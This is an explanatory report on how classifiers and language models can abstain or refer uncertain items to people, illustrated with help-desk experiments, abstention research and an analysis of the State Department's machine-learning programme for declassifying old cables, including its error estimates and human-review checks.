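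### A cut-off on the help desk tickets

The simplest method leaves the model as it is. A program keeps each label whose confidence is above a cut-off and refers the rest. Gupta's October 2026 test on help desk tickets, where a referral cost 1 and a wrong queue cost 5, gives a real curve for the word-based classifier:

| Cut-off | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.3% | 0.763 |
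| 0.50 | 81.0% | 7.9% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 3.2% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 1.8% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 0.6% | 0.673 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.60 to 0.90 removes most of the remaining mistakes, but it more than doubles the number of tickets people have to read, so the total cost goes up. DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, did better. It was right on 87.7% of tickets without a cut-off, and adding one lowered its average cost from 0.615 to 0.396.

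The larger language models had no such training. Gupta gave four of them the names of the eight queues and tested each with and without a few examples. The best of these set-ups was right on 47.7% of 1,000 tickets. Gupta then corrected the models' confidence scores and let them route a ticket only if their answer was at least 80% likely to be right. Seven of the eight set-ups referred every ticket to a person. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly. But 19 out of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 82%, barely above the break-even point.

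Many of the mistakes came from vague categories. In seven of the eight set-ups, the most common mistake was labelling a ticket "Miscellaneous" when it belonged in another category. Models also relied too heavily on single words. One model sent 80 access requests to the hardware queue, including one about a software licence. A model without a classification guide could similarly fall back on a default level.

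Gupta also used agreement as the confidence score, counting how many of the eight set-ups chose the same queue. This ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the model's own stated confidence did in seven of the eight cases. But models that agree may be making the same mistake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, especially among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

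An agency could copy Gupta's procedure by choosing the cut-off on one set of files, fixing it, and then testing it on another set. It should also expect a model that lacks the guide to refer nearly everything. The figures won't carry over to sensitivity labels, for several reasons. Gupta treated every wrong queue as equally bad, but releasing a secret is usually far worse than restricting something needlessly, and it can't be undone, whereas a misrouted ticket can be passed on. Gupta also assumed that the staff who sorted the referred tickets were always right. Even the rarest queue had about 1,230 training tickets, and the test tickets were a random sample of the same collection, so the classifiers were never tested on a subject that arose after their training.

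### Why the ranking falls short

Gupta's word-based classifier was right on 84.7% of the tickets, so with a perfect ranking, which places every correct label above every wrong one, it could have labelled 70.5% of the tickets without a mistake. If a model is right on a share a of all items and labels a share c of them, the best possible accuracy on those it labels is 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. For Gupta's classifier at 70.5% coverage, the gap is five percentage points.

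They trace the gap to five causes, all of which an agency could meet:

- Some items are ambiguous, like the paragraphs that divided the two lawyers who reviewed the Clinton files.
- The model may be too weak to find the best answer even when the evidence is clear.
- Its confidence may rank wrong labels above right ones.
- The test sample may be too small to measure the curve properly.
- Training may have been imperfect, or the documents may have changed since.

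Correcting a model's confidence scores usually leaves the paragraphs in nearly the same order, so if the model labels a fixed share of them and leaves the rest to a person, it still labels nearly the same ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, the standard correction made the confidence scores much more accurate but barely changed the gap in accuracy between the model's ordering and a perfect one. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed that gap the most, because it changed the order of the images.

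Their ideal treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they leave cases where some mistakes are worse than others to future work. That is a serious limitation for labeling sensitive information, since a model could come very close to this ideal while missing most of the secrets.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also build abstention into the model. One method, TruthRL, gives a model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether this kind of training teaches a model when to abstain or simply makes its answers better. At a fixed coverage c, they split the selective risk like this:

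selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions the model still answers. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 70 and withholds 30. Training corrected a net four answers, and the original model got 25 of the 30 withheld questions wrong. The trained model therefore makes 40 − 4 − 25 = 11 mistakes in 70 answers, or 16%.

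Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a cut-off that withheld a question when the untrained model's repeated answers varied too much in meaning. They used three small models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the untrained model got 84.3% of the questions withheld by TruthRL wrong, and 84.6% of those withheld by the cut-off. The trained models were therefore no better at choosing what to withhold. Their advantage came from better answers, with A averaging about 5%.

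This suggests training a model only for accuracy and having a separate program decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues did this with a small classifier that used the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer was correct. Selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals worse, so they needed a classifier they could refit afterwards.

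A separate program is also easier to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, but in eight of nine cases its coverage varied by less than five percentage points. With a separate program, an agency could set one cut-off for trade reports and a stricter one for intelligence reports without retraining.

The October 2026 paper *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* supports the same conclusion and also shows the limits of the approach. In its experiments with Qwen3-14B, three changes to how the model learned to abstain brought no reliable gain. A separately trained selector, which predicted whether each answer was right, raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. On questions from another collection, the same selector did better than the original confidence cut-off, but 43% of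 the answers it let through were wrong, and it would have scored better under the paper's scoring by letting none through. A selector trained on one office's cables could do just as badly on another's.

### Telling the model what mistakes cost

An agency might hope to avoid all this by putting the penalties in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt stating that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also included five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence, and an instruction to give a confidence. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it guess to check whether it had been right to abstain.

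GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects when simply asked, and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the new prompt it answered 56% and got 36% wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. Each part of the prompt mattered:

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% |
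| Without the points | 76% | 43% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without asking for a confidence | 25% | 26% |

The last version looks safest, but it also withheld many more answers that would have been right.

The model did not use the points to calculate when to answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) on average, which beats the 0.4 points for abstaining only when p is above 0.7. A model that followed this rule with accurate confidence would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but its selective risk hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5% (both without the principles). When they offered 40 points for abstaining, it should never have answered, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it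 would have got right.

At the same coverage, a plain cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini, about equally well for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and worse for Llama 3 8B. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in how well abstention picked out wrong answers. That average combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, the weakest of the three. An agency with a good model should probably ask it for probabilities and let a program apply the penalties.

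### Choosing the right person

Reviewers know different things, and a method called learning to defer can take this into account. A developer trains a program to predict when a particular expert would do better than the model, even if the expert is not better overall. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), the expert was a general language model. A small model trained on medical text passed some cases to it because it was better on certain texts, though less accurate on the whole task. The program chose those cases based on the small model's confidence and features of the text.

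Suppose a name on a cable's distribution list has a 10% chance of being sensitive to the CIA. Releasing a sensitive name counts as a loss of 20 units, and restricting a harmless one counts as a loss of 1. Without review, the expected loss is 2 if the name is released and 0.9 if it is restricted. Review by the State Department adds a loss of 0.3 and misses half of the sensitive names, so its expected loss is 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.3. Review by the CIA adds 0.6 but catches every sensitive name, so its expected loss is 0.6. The program should therefore send the name to the CIA.

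To learn this, the program needs examples of how each reviewer labels similar material. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which gives the theory for several experts, leaves the case without such examples to future work. An agency would lack these examples if it kept only the final label and did not record who first proposed which label.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

A cut-off that worked on a test set may have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to allow for this:

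1. Run the model on a calibration set, a collection of labelled documents that it did not see in training.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the labels the model would keep and the mistakes among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, high enough that the true rate would rarely exceed it.
4. Choose the cut-off with the highest coverage whose bound is below the target. If no bound is low enough, certify no cut-off.

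Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 5%, and a single cut-off keeps 200 labels. If five of those labels are wrong, the observed error rate is only 2.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 5.2%, so the cut-off fails. If four are wrong, the bound is about 4.5% and the cut-off passes. Someone who tries many cut-offs needs a stricter bound for each, because one could pass by chance.

The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole. If an agency repeated it with many fresh calibration sets, at most 5% of the attempts would produce a cut-off with a true selective risk above the target. It does not guarantee that any particular paragraph will be labelled correctly, or that the model will label a given number of paragraphs. For Qwen2.5-14B, the procedure certified a cut-off for a 5% target on common-sense questions in all 100 repetitions. The model then answered about two thirds of the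 new questions and got 4.4% of those wrong on average. The procedure never found a cut-off for the weaker Vicuna-7B.

Vicuna-13B had a certified cut-off in 14 of the 100 repetitions, and its error rate on new questions averaged 5.5% in those 14. Attempts that certify no cut-off count as successes, so when a target is barely reachable, the few attempts that do certify one may mostly do so by chance. Dong and Shinnou's main proof relies on the stricter bound for multiple cut-offs, but they left it out of the program they ran, which may have made such chance results more common.

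The guarantee also assumes that the new documents and the calibration set are as alike as if they had been shuffled together and then split at random. Suppose 2% of the labels a model keeps are wrong on routine cables and 20% are wrong on cables about a crisis. If a tenth of the kept labels are on crisis cables, the model's selective risk is 3.8%. If war breaks out and that share rises to 40%, the risk rises to 9.2%, even though the model and the cut-off haven't changed.

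Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this kind of failure. When they changed the mix of easy and hard science questions, the standard method exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set error limits for each difficulty level as well as overall. With the original mix of questions, this ended the violations for two of three models, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other.

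It is also hard to certify separate error limits for small groups. Salem and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples. Even if a model makes no mistakes on 30 examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 9.5%. An agency with only a dozen known examples of some kind of secret could not certify a useful limit for it.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift and then choosing the cut-offs again. This takes little computing, but an agency would need freshly reviewed documents to do it. An agency watching the confidence scores could also miss a new kind of secret if the model confidently labels it harmless.

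### Secrets that look harmless

Confident mistakes on rare items are the most dangerous failure, because abstention does nothing to stop them. The model in the first example of 10,000 paragraphs missed 40 of the 200 sensitive ones and wrongly marked 160 harmless ones. Suppose it now refers the 1,000 paragraphs it is least sure about:

| | Truly sensitive | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
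| Model's label: sensitive | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Model's label: harmless | 40 | 8,935 | 8,975 |
| Referred to a person | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

At 90% coverage, selective risk has fallen from 2% to 0.5%, and people are spared 155 false alarms. But the model still releases the same 40 sensitive paragraphs as before, which is two thirds of the 60 it labelled itself. Documents like the Secret cable about a hotel booking in Cairo are easy to miss this way.

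Better calibration would not necessarily help either, because a calibrated model could give all 8,975 paragraphs that it labelled harmless the same 0.45% chance of being sensitive. If the penalty is 0.3 for each review and 20 for each leak, releasing them all without review has the lower expected penalty. If the penalty for a leak is more than about 67, a person should read all 8,975.

### A separate limit for each label

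One remedy is to limit the errors on sensitive and harmless items separately. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) presents a method for this. Like the rule based on costs, the method uses two cut-offs and leaves the items in between to a person. For each true label, it limits the error rate among the items that the model labels itself. In the table, these rates are 67% (40/60) for sensitive paragraphs and 0.06% (5/8,940) for harmless ones. A 5% limit on each rate would rule out this model's cut-offs, although a 5% limit on overall selective risk would allow them.

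Grouping the paragraphs by their true label is important, because someone who checked only those the model labelled harmless would find that 99.55% of them were harmless.

Rava and Gang test every pair of cut-offs on sensitive and non-sensitive calibration examples, then combine the pairs that pass so that the model labels as many items as possible. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, both error rates stay within their limits. The method calculates one error rate among the truly sensitive items and the other among the rest, so the guarantee still holds if the proportion of sensitive items changes. An agency could calibrate on a collection that is half sensitive and use the result in an archive that is 2% sensitive. But the guarantee fails if the sensitive documents change, for example because a new programme has produced a new kind of secret.

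Stricter error limits mean more work for people. In one of Rava and Gang's simulations, with a 10% limit on each kind of error and 500 calibration examples of each kind, the method referred 42% of items to a person, while a rule based on perfect knowledge of the data would have referred 19%. Collecting calibration examples would also take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a model mislabels fewer than 1% of the sensitive paragraphs it handles itself, testers need at least 299 such paragraphs with no mistakes. At a 2% base rate, they would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen paragraphs to find that many, and more if the model refers some of them.

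An agency might reasonably choose a slightly different limit, on the share of all sensitive paragraphs that the model releases. Suppose a model refers 195 of the 200 sensitive paragraphs, labels five itself and gets one wrong. Its error rate on sensitive paragraphs is 20% by Rava and Gang's measure, but it has released only one of the 200. They avoid dividing by all 200 because a model could then get a low error rate just by labeling few paragraphs. That is acceptable for limiting leaks, because a referred paragraph is still protected and the agency can see the extra work in the coverage figure.

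If the 40 paragraphs the model missed have the same scores as the 8,935 harmless ones, no cut-off can separate them. People would then have to read about 6,700 paragraphs, three quarters of the whole pile, to cut the number of leaks from 40 to 10. A model given the classification guide and a list of protected names might score some of the 40 differently. For subjects where a single leak could kill someone, the agency could refer paragraphs to a person by rule, whatever the model's confidence. For example, it could refer every report from the private office where the clerk works.

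## What happened when the State Department let a model sort its cables?

In 2023 the State Department began using a model with two cut-offs to help decide which of its old cables to declassify. The programme is probably the best-documented use of a model on real classified documents, although the department produced nearly all of the published figures.

The cables were about to turn 25 years old, when they would be due for automatic declassification. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the reviews, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that his staff handled more than 100,000 cables a year and would have to handle more than 650,000 by 2030. The staff had been reading the cables one by one. Eric Stein, a senior official, asked in the transcript of the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) why the department spent so much effort on the reviews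 when reviewers declassified 98% to 99% of the records.

### Learning from past reviews

Five data scientists built the model in about three months, starting in October 2022. It cost about $400,000, Federal News Network reported. The model was a classifier, not a generative language model like ChatGPT. The team trained it on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. Stein acknowledged that this meant assuming the reviewers had been perfect, "which is of course a risk".

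The model gave each new cable a single score from 0 to 1. The score was low if the cable resembled those that reviewers had declassified and high if it resembled those they had exempted. If the invented cable from the small kingdom came up for review in 2051, its five paragraphs would share one score, even if only the paragraph about the clerk still needed to be classified.

Cables below the lower cut-off went into a "declassify" group and cables above the upper one into an "exempt" group. People decided the rest. A diagram in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (2024), by the department's data scientists Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, shows the cut-offs at 0.10 and 0.90. But the test results in the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) use 0.01 as the lower cut-off. The 0.10 may have been just an illustration, or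 the team may have changed the setting later.

To test the model, the team compared its decisions on 78,023 cables from 1997 with those of the people who had reviewed the same cables in 2022:

| Model's decision | Reviewers declassified | Reviewers exempted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,361 | 346 | 48,707 |
| Undecided | about 26,790 | about 1,640 | 28,433 |
| Exempt | 164 | 719 | 883 |
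| Total | about 75,320 | about 2,710 | 78,023 |

(The approximate figures follow from the department's statement that 3.47% of the cables were exempt.)

The reviewers agreed with 99.29% of the model's decisions to declassify and 81.43% of its decisions to exempt. Testing on a later year made sense because the department wanted to use the model on later years. The original markings were also less of a problem than in the WikiLeaks tests, since every cable was Confidential or Secret and the model had to predict whether to declassify or exempt it.

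Among the cables it decided, the model wrongly declassified 346 and wrongly exempted 164, about half as many. These counts don't really support Charlston's interpretation of the lower figure for exemptions as a sign that the model was overprotective by design. The caution came instead from the procedure around the model, in which people would check every exemption before it became final.

### The 97% to 99% headline

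The department reported that the model agreed with human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time, and FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* repeated the figure. The National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) quoted a stronger press claim that the model was as accurate as human professionals 97% to 99% of the time. Agreement with reviewers doesn't establish that level of accuracy, because reviewers make mistakes. Stein said that some disagreements came from faulty data rather than from the review decisions.

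The bigger problem is that nearly all of the cables were harmless. A program that declassified all 78,023 without reading them would have matched the reviewers' decisions 96.53% of the time, as the department noted on its own slide. The same program would have scored about 98% on the 1998 cables, because the department eventually declassified about that share of them.

The slide gives the model's accuracy as 98.97%, but this leaves out the cables on which it was undecided. On the 49,590 cables that the model did decide, declassifying everything would have scored 97.85%. The model's real lead was therefore about 1.1 percentage points, less than half of what the slide suggests. (At the September 2023 meeting, the department's chief data scientist put the agreement at "around 96%", which is closer to the score for declassifying everything.)

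The model was still much more useful than that lead suggests. Declassifying all 49,590 cables would have released 1,065 exempt ones, and the model caught 719 of those. If reviewers had read only the cables the model exempted or left undecided, they would have read 38% of the collection and found about 87% of the exempt cables, compared with about 38% if they had read the same number of cables at random.

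The remaining 13% are the 346 exempt cables that the model put in the "declassify" group. The model misclassified about a third of the exempt cables that it decided itself. The department has not published how serious these mistakes were. The error rate would be the same whether the misclassified cables all contained stale remarks about trade talks or a few of them identified human sources.

### What the cut-offs imply

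Under the earlier rule with two cut-offs, where r is the cost of a review, the cut-offs in the diagram mean that

r / C_under = 0.10 and 1 − r / C_over = 0.90,

so C_under and C_over are both 10r. Releasing an exempt cable would then be no worse than withholding a harmless one, and either mistake would be as bad as ten reviews. Few officials would accept that. With the lower cut-off at 0.01, C_under rises to 100r, or ten times C_over. If a review takes five minutes, releasing an exempt cable would be as bad as about eight hours of work. That still seems low for a cable that names a source.

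These calculations apply only if the scores are true probabilities, and the high scores clearly were not. If every cable scored above 0.90 had at least a 90% chance of being exempt, reviewers should have rejected at most about 88 of the 883 exemptions, but they rejected 164. The low scores are harder to check because the department has not published each cable's score. Fewer than 1% of the cables scored below 0.01 were exempt, as expected if the scores were true probabilities. But if most of those cables scored about 0.001, only about 50 should have been exempt, instead of 346.

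According to Stehle and colleagues, the team set the cut-offs to give a test error rate of about 1%, and the department's slides describe balancing accuracy against the labour saved. A single limit on the error rate treats both kinds of error alike, and the team did not base the cut-offs on how serious each kind is.

The upper cut-off also mattered less in practice than the diagram suggests. People checked every exemption, so a cable scored 0.95 got a human review just like one scored 0.50. Only the lower cut-off determined which cables could be declassified without anyone reading them.

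### Sorting the 1998 cables

In 2023 the model sorted the 121,536 cables from 1998 in about 20 minutes. It put 72,891 (60%) in the "declassify" group and 1,427 (1%) in the "exempt" group, and left 47,218 (39%) undecided. Reviewers then checked all 1,427 exemptions and a random sample of the "declassify" group.

The team retrained the model on the results and ran it again, which reduced the undecided share from 39% to 8% and raised the "declassify" share to 91%. Reviewers then did a second check:

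| Check | Model's decision | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| First | Exempt | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Second | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Second | Exempt | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

The last row stands out because the reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 exemptions, when they should have rejected about 61. Stehle and colleagues explained that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance, and that the problem went away after the department went over the policy with them.

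This may well be true. Reviewers do make mistakes, and a model trained on many past decisions could show that a team's practice has drifted. But the model was retrained between the two checks, which could have made it worse at recognising exempt cables. The 405 cables may also have been harder, if the first version had left most of them undecided. Stehle and colleagues don't give the agreement rate after the correction, which would help show how much of the gap the misreading explains.

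The department's explanation also casts some doubt on the 99.5% in the row above. Rejecting an exemption meant declassifying the cable, so the reviewers' misreading made them too willing to release. If they also misread the guidance this way when they checked the "declassify" sample, they would have approved the release of some cables that they should have exempted. A second review of those 2,037 cables would have been worthwhile, but Stehle and colleagues don't mention one.

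The model also changed a surprising amount for so little new material. The first check added about 3,000 decisions, while the team had used more than 300,000 cables to train and test the original model. Raising the lower cut-off from 0.01 to 0.10 would also have moved many cables out of the undecided group, but it is unclear from the published account whether the cut-offs changed.

### How many exempt cables got through?

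In the end, people decided about 20% of the 1998 cables, and exempted about 2,400. The department accepted the model's decision to declassify the other 80%, or about 97,200 cables, most of which nobody had read. Several published error rates can give an estimate of how many of these should have been exempt:

| Cables | Error rate used | Exempt cables wrongly declassified |
|---|---|---|
| First sort, 72,891 | 0.1%, from the first check | about 70 |
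| First sort, 72,891 | 0.71%, from the 1997 test | about 520 |
| Final result, about 97,200 | 0.5%, from the second check | about 490 |
| Final result, about 97,200 | 0.71%, from the 1997 test | about 690 |

The third row is probably the best guide because it uses the retrained model and cables from the right year. But it rests on only about ten disagreements, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 230 to 880. If it was 490, the process missed about one in six of the cables that should have stayed classified.

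These estimates all assume that the reviewers judged the samples correctly, that the sampled cables were typical of those the department accepted, and that no later step caught the mistakes. The department ran further searches for highly sensitive material, so fewer exempt cables may have reached the public. But if the reviewers were too lenient in the second check, the true number would be higher.

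The department's own summary allows for even more errors. Stehle and colleagues put the accuracy of the accepted decisions at 99%, plus or minus one percentage point, which means between zero and about 1,900 mistakes in 97,200 cables.

People working alone would have missed some exempt cables too, so the number of mistaken releases should be compared with the number a full human review would have made. The department could estimate the second number by having two teams review the same cables independently, but it has published no such estimate. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* reports that when someone at the 2023 meeting asked about wrongly released records, Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?" Stein was right that some risk is unavoidable, but the department can't judge whether this risk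 is acceptable without knowing how it compares with the risk of human review.

### New topics

A model trained on cables from 1995 to 1997 had no examples about the nuclear tests India and Pakistan conducted in May 1998. Reviewers also supplied the first training labels in 2020 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the model might have rated an old report about Ukraine's weaknesses as less sensitive than a reviewer in 2023 would.

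The department's answer was to retrain the model every year on newly reviewed cables. In the first year, according to Charlston, staff reviewed a sample of 1998 cables and retrained the model before it sorted the rest, but Stehle and colleagues wrote that the retraining came after the first sort. The team also planned to ask the department's historians which events of each year the model should cover.

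Historians' advice could help where random checks are weak. The first check covered about 2% of the cables in the "declassify" group. If 50 cables in that group were about a new and sensitive subject, the sample had about a one in three chance of missing them all. Reviewers could reduce this risk by sampling more heavily from subjects that were new that year.

Cables from 2001 turn 25 in 2026. Those written after the September 11 attacks probably include a lot about counterterrorism that has no close equivalent in cables from the 1990s, so they would be a much harder test than the 1998 cables were.

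### Other agencies' secrets

When the department reported that 98% of the 1998 cables were declassified, it meant only that it did not object to their release. Other agencies still had to decide whether to release their own information in the cables, and the estimates above do not include those agencies' secrets.

Charlston wrote that other agencies' information confused the model. This is understandable, since the model had learned only from State Department reviewers. Staff had long used keyword searches to find cables containing such information. By June 2024 the team was still improving a model for referring cables to other agencies, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

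### The labour saved

In 2023 Charlston said the programme had saved more than 60% of the labour, even after counting the data scientists' time. Stehle and colleagues later claimed that it saved over 80% of the reviewers' time and cut the annual review to 20 weeks. The 80% matches the share of cables that people no longer had to decide on, so it may overstate the hours saved, because the cables left to people were difficult for the model and probably take longer to read.

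The saving is large on either figure, but it may not last. If the number of cables reaches 650,000 in 2030 and people still have to decide 20% of them, they will have 130,000 to read, slightly more than the entire 1998 collection. The department will need to send people a smaller share to keep their workload where it was before the model, which means relying more on the model's decisions to declassify.

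Other records are likely to be harder to sort than cables, which have a fairly uniform format. Stein said the model would probably start to break down on an email with two or three types of attachment. The department's classified emails numbered 12 million in 2018 alone.

### Since 2024

By June 2024 the process had covered 450,000 cables, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024). That total probably includes many of the cables from 1995 to 1997 that the team used to train and test the model. The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) said that the model had helped review cables from 1999 and that the department was still exploring its use on other kinds of records.

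In May 2026 Timothy Kootz, a State Department official, told Federal News Network (2026) that the department's AI tools reviewed records "faster and more consistently than a human team". He expected the number of cables to grow fivefold in the coming years. The claim about speed is plausible. A program that declassified everything would also be consistent, so consistency is a weaker reason to trust the tools.

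The department has also become more willing to release old information. In June, Powers (2026) told other agencies in *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* that they no longer had to consult the department about most of its information from before 2006. ISOO (2026) expected this to speed up declassification. The waiver covers State Department information in other agencies' files, so it doesn't directly change how the model sorts cables. But if the department's own reviewers become more lenient too, a model trained on their earlier decisions will withhold more than they would, unless the team retrains it.

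There appear to be no public error rates for the cables from 1999 onwards, and no public independent audit. In January 2025 Dillon Bergin asked the department for its internal audits and safety assessments of the programme. The department later closed the request, according to correspondence Bergin published in *Auditing and testing of artificial intelligence FOIA programs*.

To find the model's mistakes, outsiders would need to check the 1998 cables that it declassified and nobody read. The department began its online releases with cables from 1997, and it was still posting cables from that year in early 2025. People had already reviewed nearly all of the 1997 cables, according to the Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation's *Minutes* (2022).

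## Do human checks on machine labels work, and what do current programmes require?

The State Department had people check its model's exemptions and a sample of its releases. Other agencies now promise that employees will review whatever their AI tools recommend. These checks help only if people notice the model's mistakes, which may be harder after they have seen its answer.

### Eight people and a simulated classifier

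McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, tested this with eight people who were not professional reviewers but had a background in politics or international relations and knew the UK's Freedom of Information Act. Each read three batches of 20 real government documents, looking for personal information and anything that could harm international relations. Expert reviewers had already judged five documents in each batch to be sensitive.

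The participants read one batch without help. With another, the screen showed suggestions from a simulated classifier that caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the 15 harmless ones. With the last batch, every suggestion matched the experts' labels. Adding up the published results for the eight participants gives these totals:

| Suggestions shown | Sensitive documents found, out of 40 | Harmless documents wrongly flagged, out of 120 | Words read per minute |
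|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 38 | 151 |
| Some wrong | 23 | 24 | 260 |
| All correct | 34 | 27 | 244 |

The suggestions helped a great deal. Without them, the participants' balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But adding a person made the labels no better than those of the flawed classifier alone, which would have found 24 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 24 of the 120.

Participants rejected 33 of 160 suggestions even when every suggestion was correct, so they weren't just copying. They knew that the classifier could be wrong, and they were supposed to highlight the sensitive passages in any document they called sensitive. Accepting a "harmless" suggestion took only a short comment. The suggestions sped people up most on these documents, which would also contain any missed secrets.

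The totals allow only a rough estimate of how often people caught sensitive documents that the classifier missed. When every suggestion was correct, participants accepted 85% of the "sensitive" ones. If they accepted the flawed classifier's correct "sensitive" suggestions at the same rate, they accepted about 20 of the 24, and so found only about three of the 16 sensitive documents it missed. That is about one in six, compared with one in three for people who saw no suggestions. The numbers are tiny and each batch contained different documents, so this is only weak evidence of over-reliance.

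People also read about as fast with the flawed classifier as with the perfect one, so an agency can't conclude from faster reviewing that the suggestions are good.

The screen also showed the classifier's confidence score. Participants tended to agree with the classifier more often when its score was higher, but with eight participants McDonald and colleagues could not establish a difference between any two confidence levels. The scores had no clear effect on reading speed. The researchers had assigned them largely at random, checking only that they looked credible, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate scores would help people find a model's mistakes.

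Professional reviewers might do better, or might need the help less, but their judgements are not a perfect standard. A single expert had labelled each document in the experiment, and in an earlier test four experts agreed only moderately.

### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) gives the example of a US strike on an elementary school in Iran in March, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children. A Bloomberg investigation listed officials' over-reliance on an AI system among the preventable mistakes behind the strike. In another case, a chatbot wrongly told a military analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying material for nuclear weapons, which nearly set off an American operation against the ship. These cases show how much harm over-reliance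 can do, but they don't give a rate of over-reliance that an agency could apply to its own reviewers.

Reviewers of sensitive records also have a reason to be more sceptical of "harmless" labels than of "sensitive" ones. If a reviewer wrongly overrules a "harmless" label, the document stays protected and few people will complain, but if they overrule a "sensitive" label and a leak follows, the system's log shows who did it. Human review may therefore catch some under-labelling while approving most over-labelling. McDonald and colleagues argued in their 2019 paper on sensitivity review that reviewers would need some assurance that nobody would use the logs of their decisions against them.

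To measure over-reliance, an agency could take documents with well-established labels, attach wrong suggestions to some of them, and count how many of those suggestions its reviewers accept. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong suggestions, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and the agency should stop relying on human approval to remove most errors.

### How many documents should an auditor read?

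Reviewers who read only the documents that a model refers to them can't find mistakes in those it labels with high confidence. In the earlier example of abstention, even perfect reviewers would have missed the 40 sensitive paragraphs among the 8,975 that the model labelled harmless. To find such mistakes, someone also has to read a random sample of the paragraphs labelled with high confidence. A sample of about 650 of the 8,975 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40.

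If a share e of the released documents should have been withheld, a random sample of n documents contains no mistakes with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

For an error rate of 0.1%, n is 2,995. Dividing three by the error rate gives almost the same answer.

| Error rate to detect | Documents to sample |
|---|---|
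| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the collection barely affects how many documents an auditor needs to check, provided the collection is much larger than the sample. The auditor would need to check about 2,950 documents from a collection of 97,200, and about 2,990 from a million. Checking 2,995 documents at five minutes each takes about 250 hours. The State Department's first check covered 1,587 of the cables its model had marked for declassification, which was enough to detect an error rate of 0.2% but not 0.1%.

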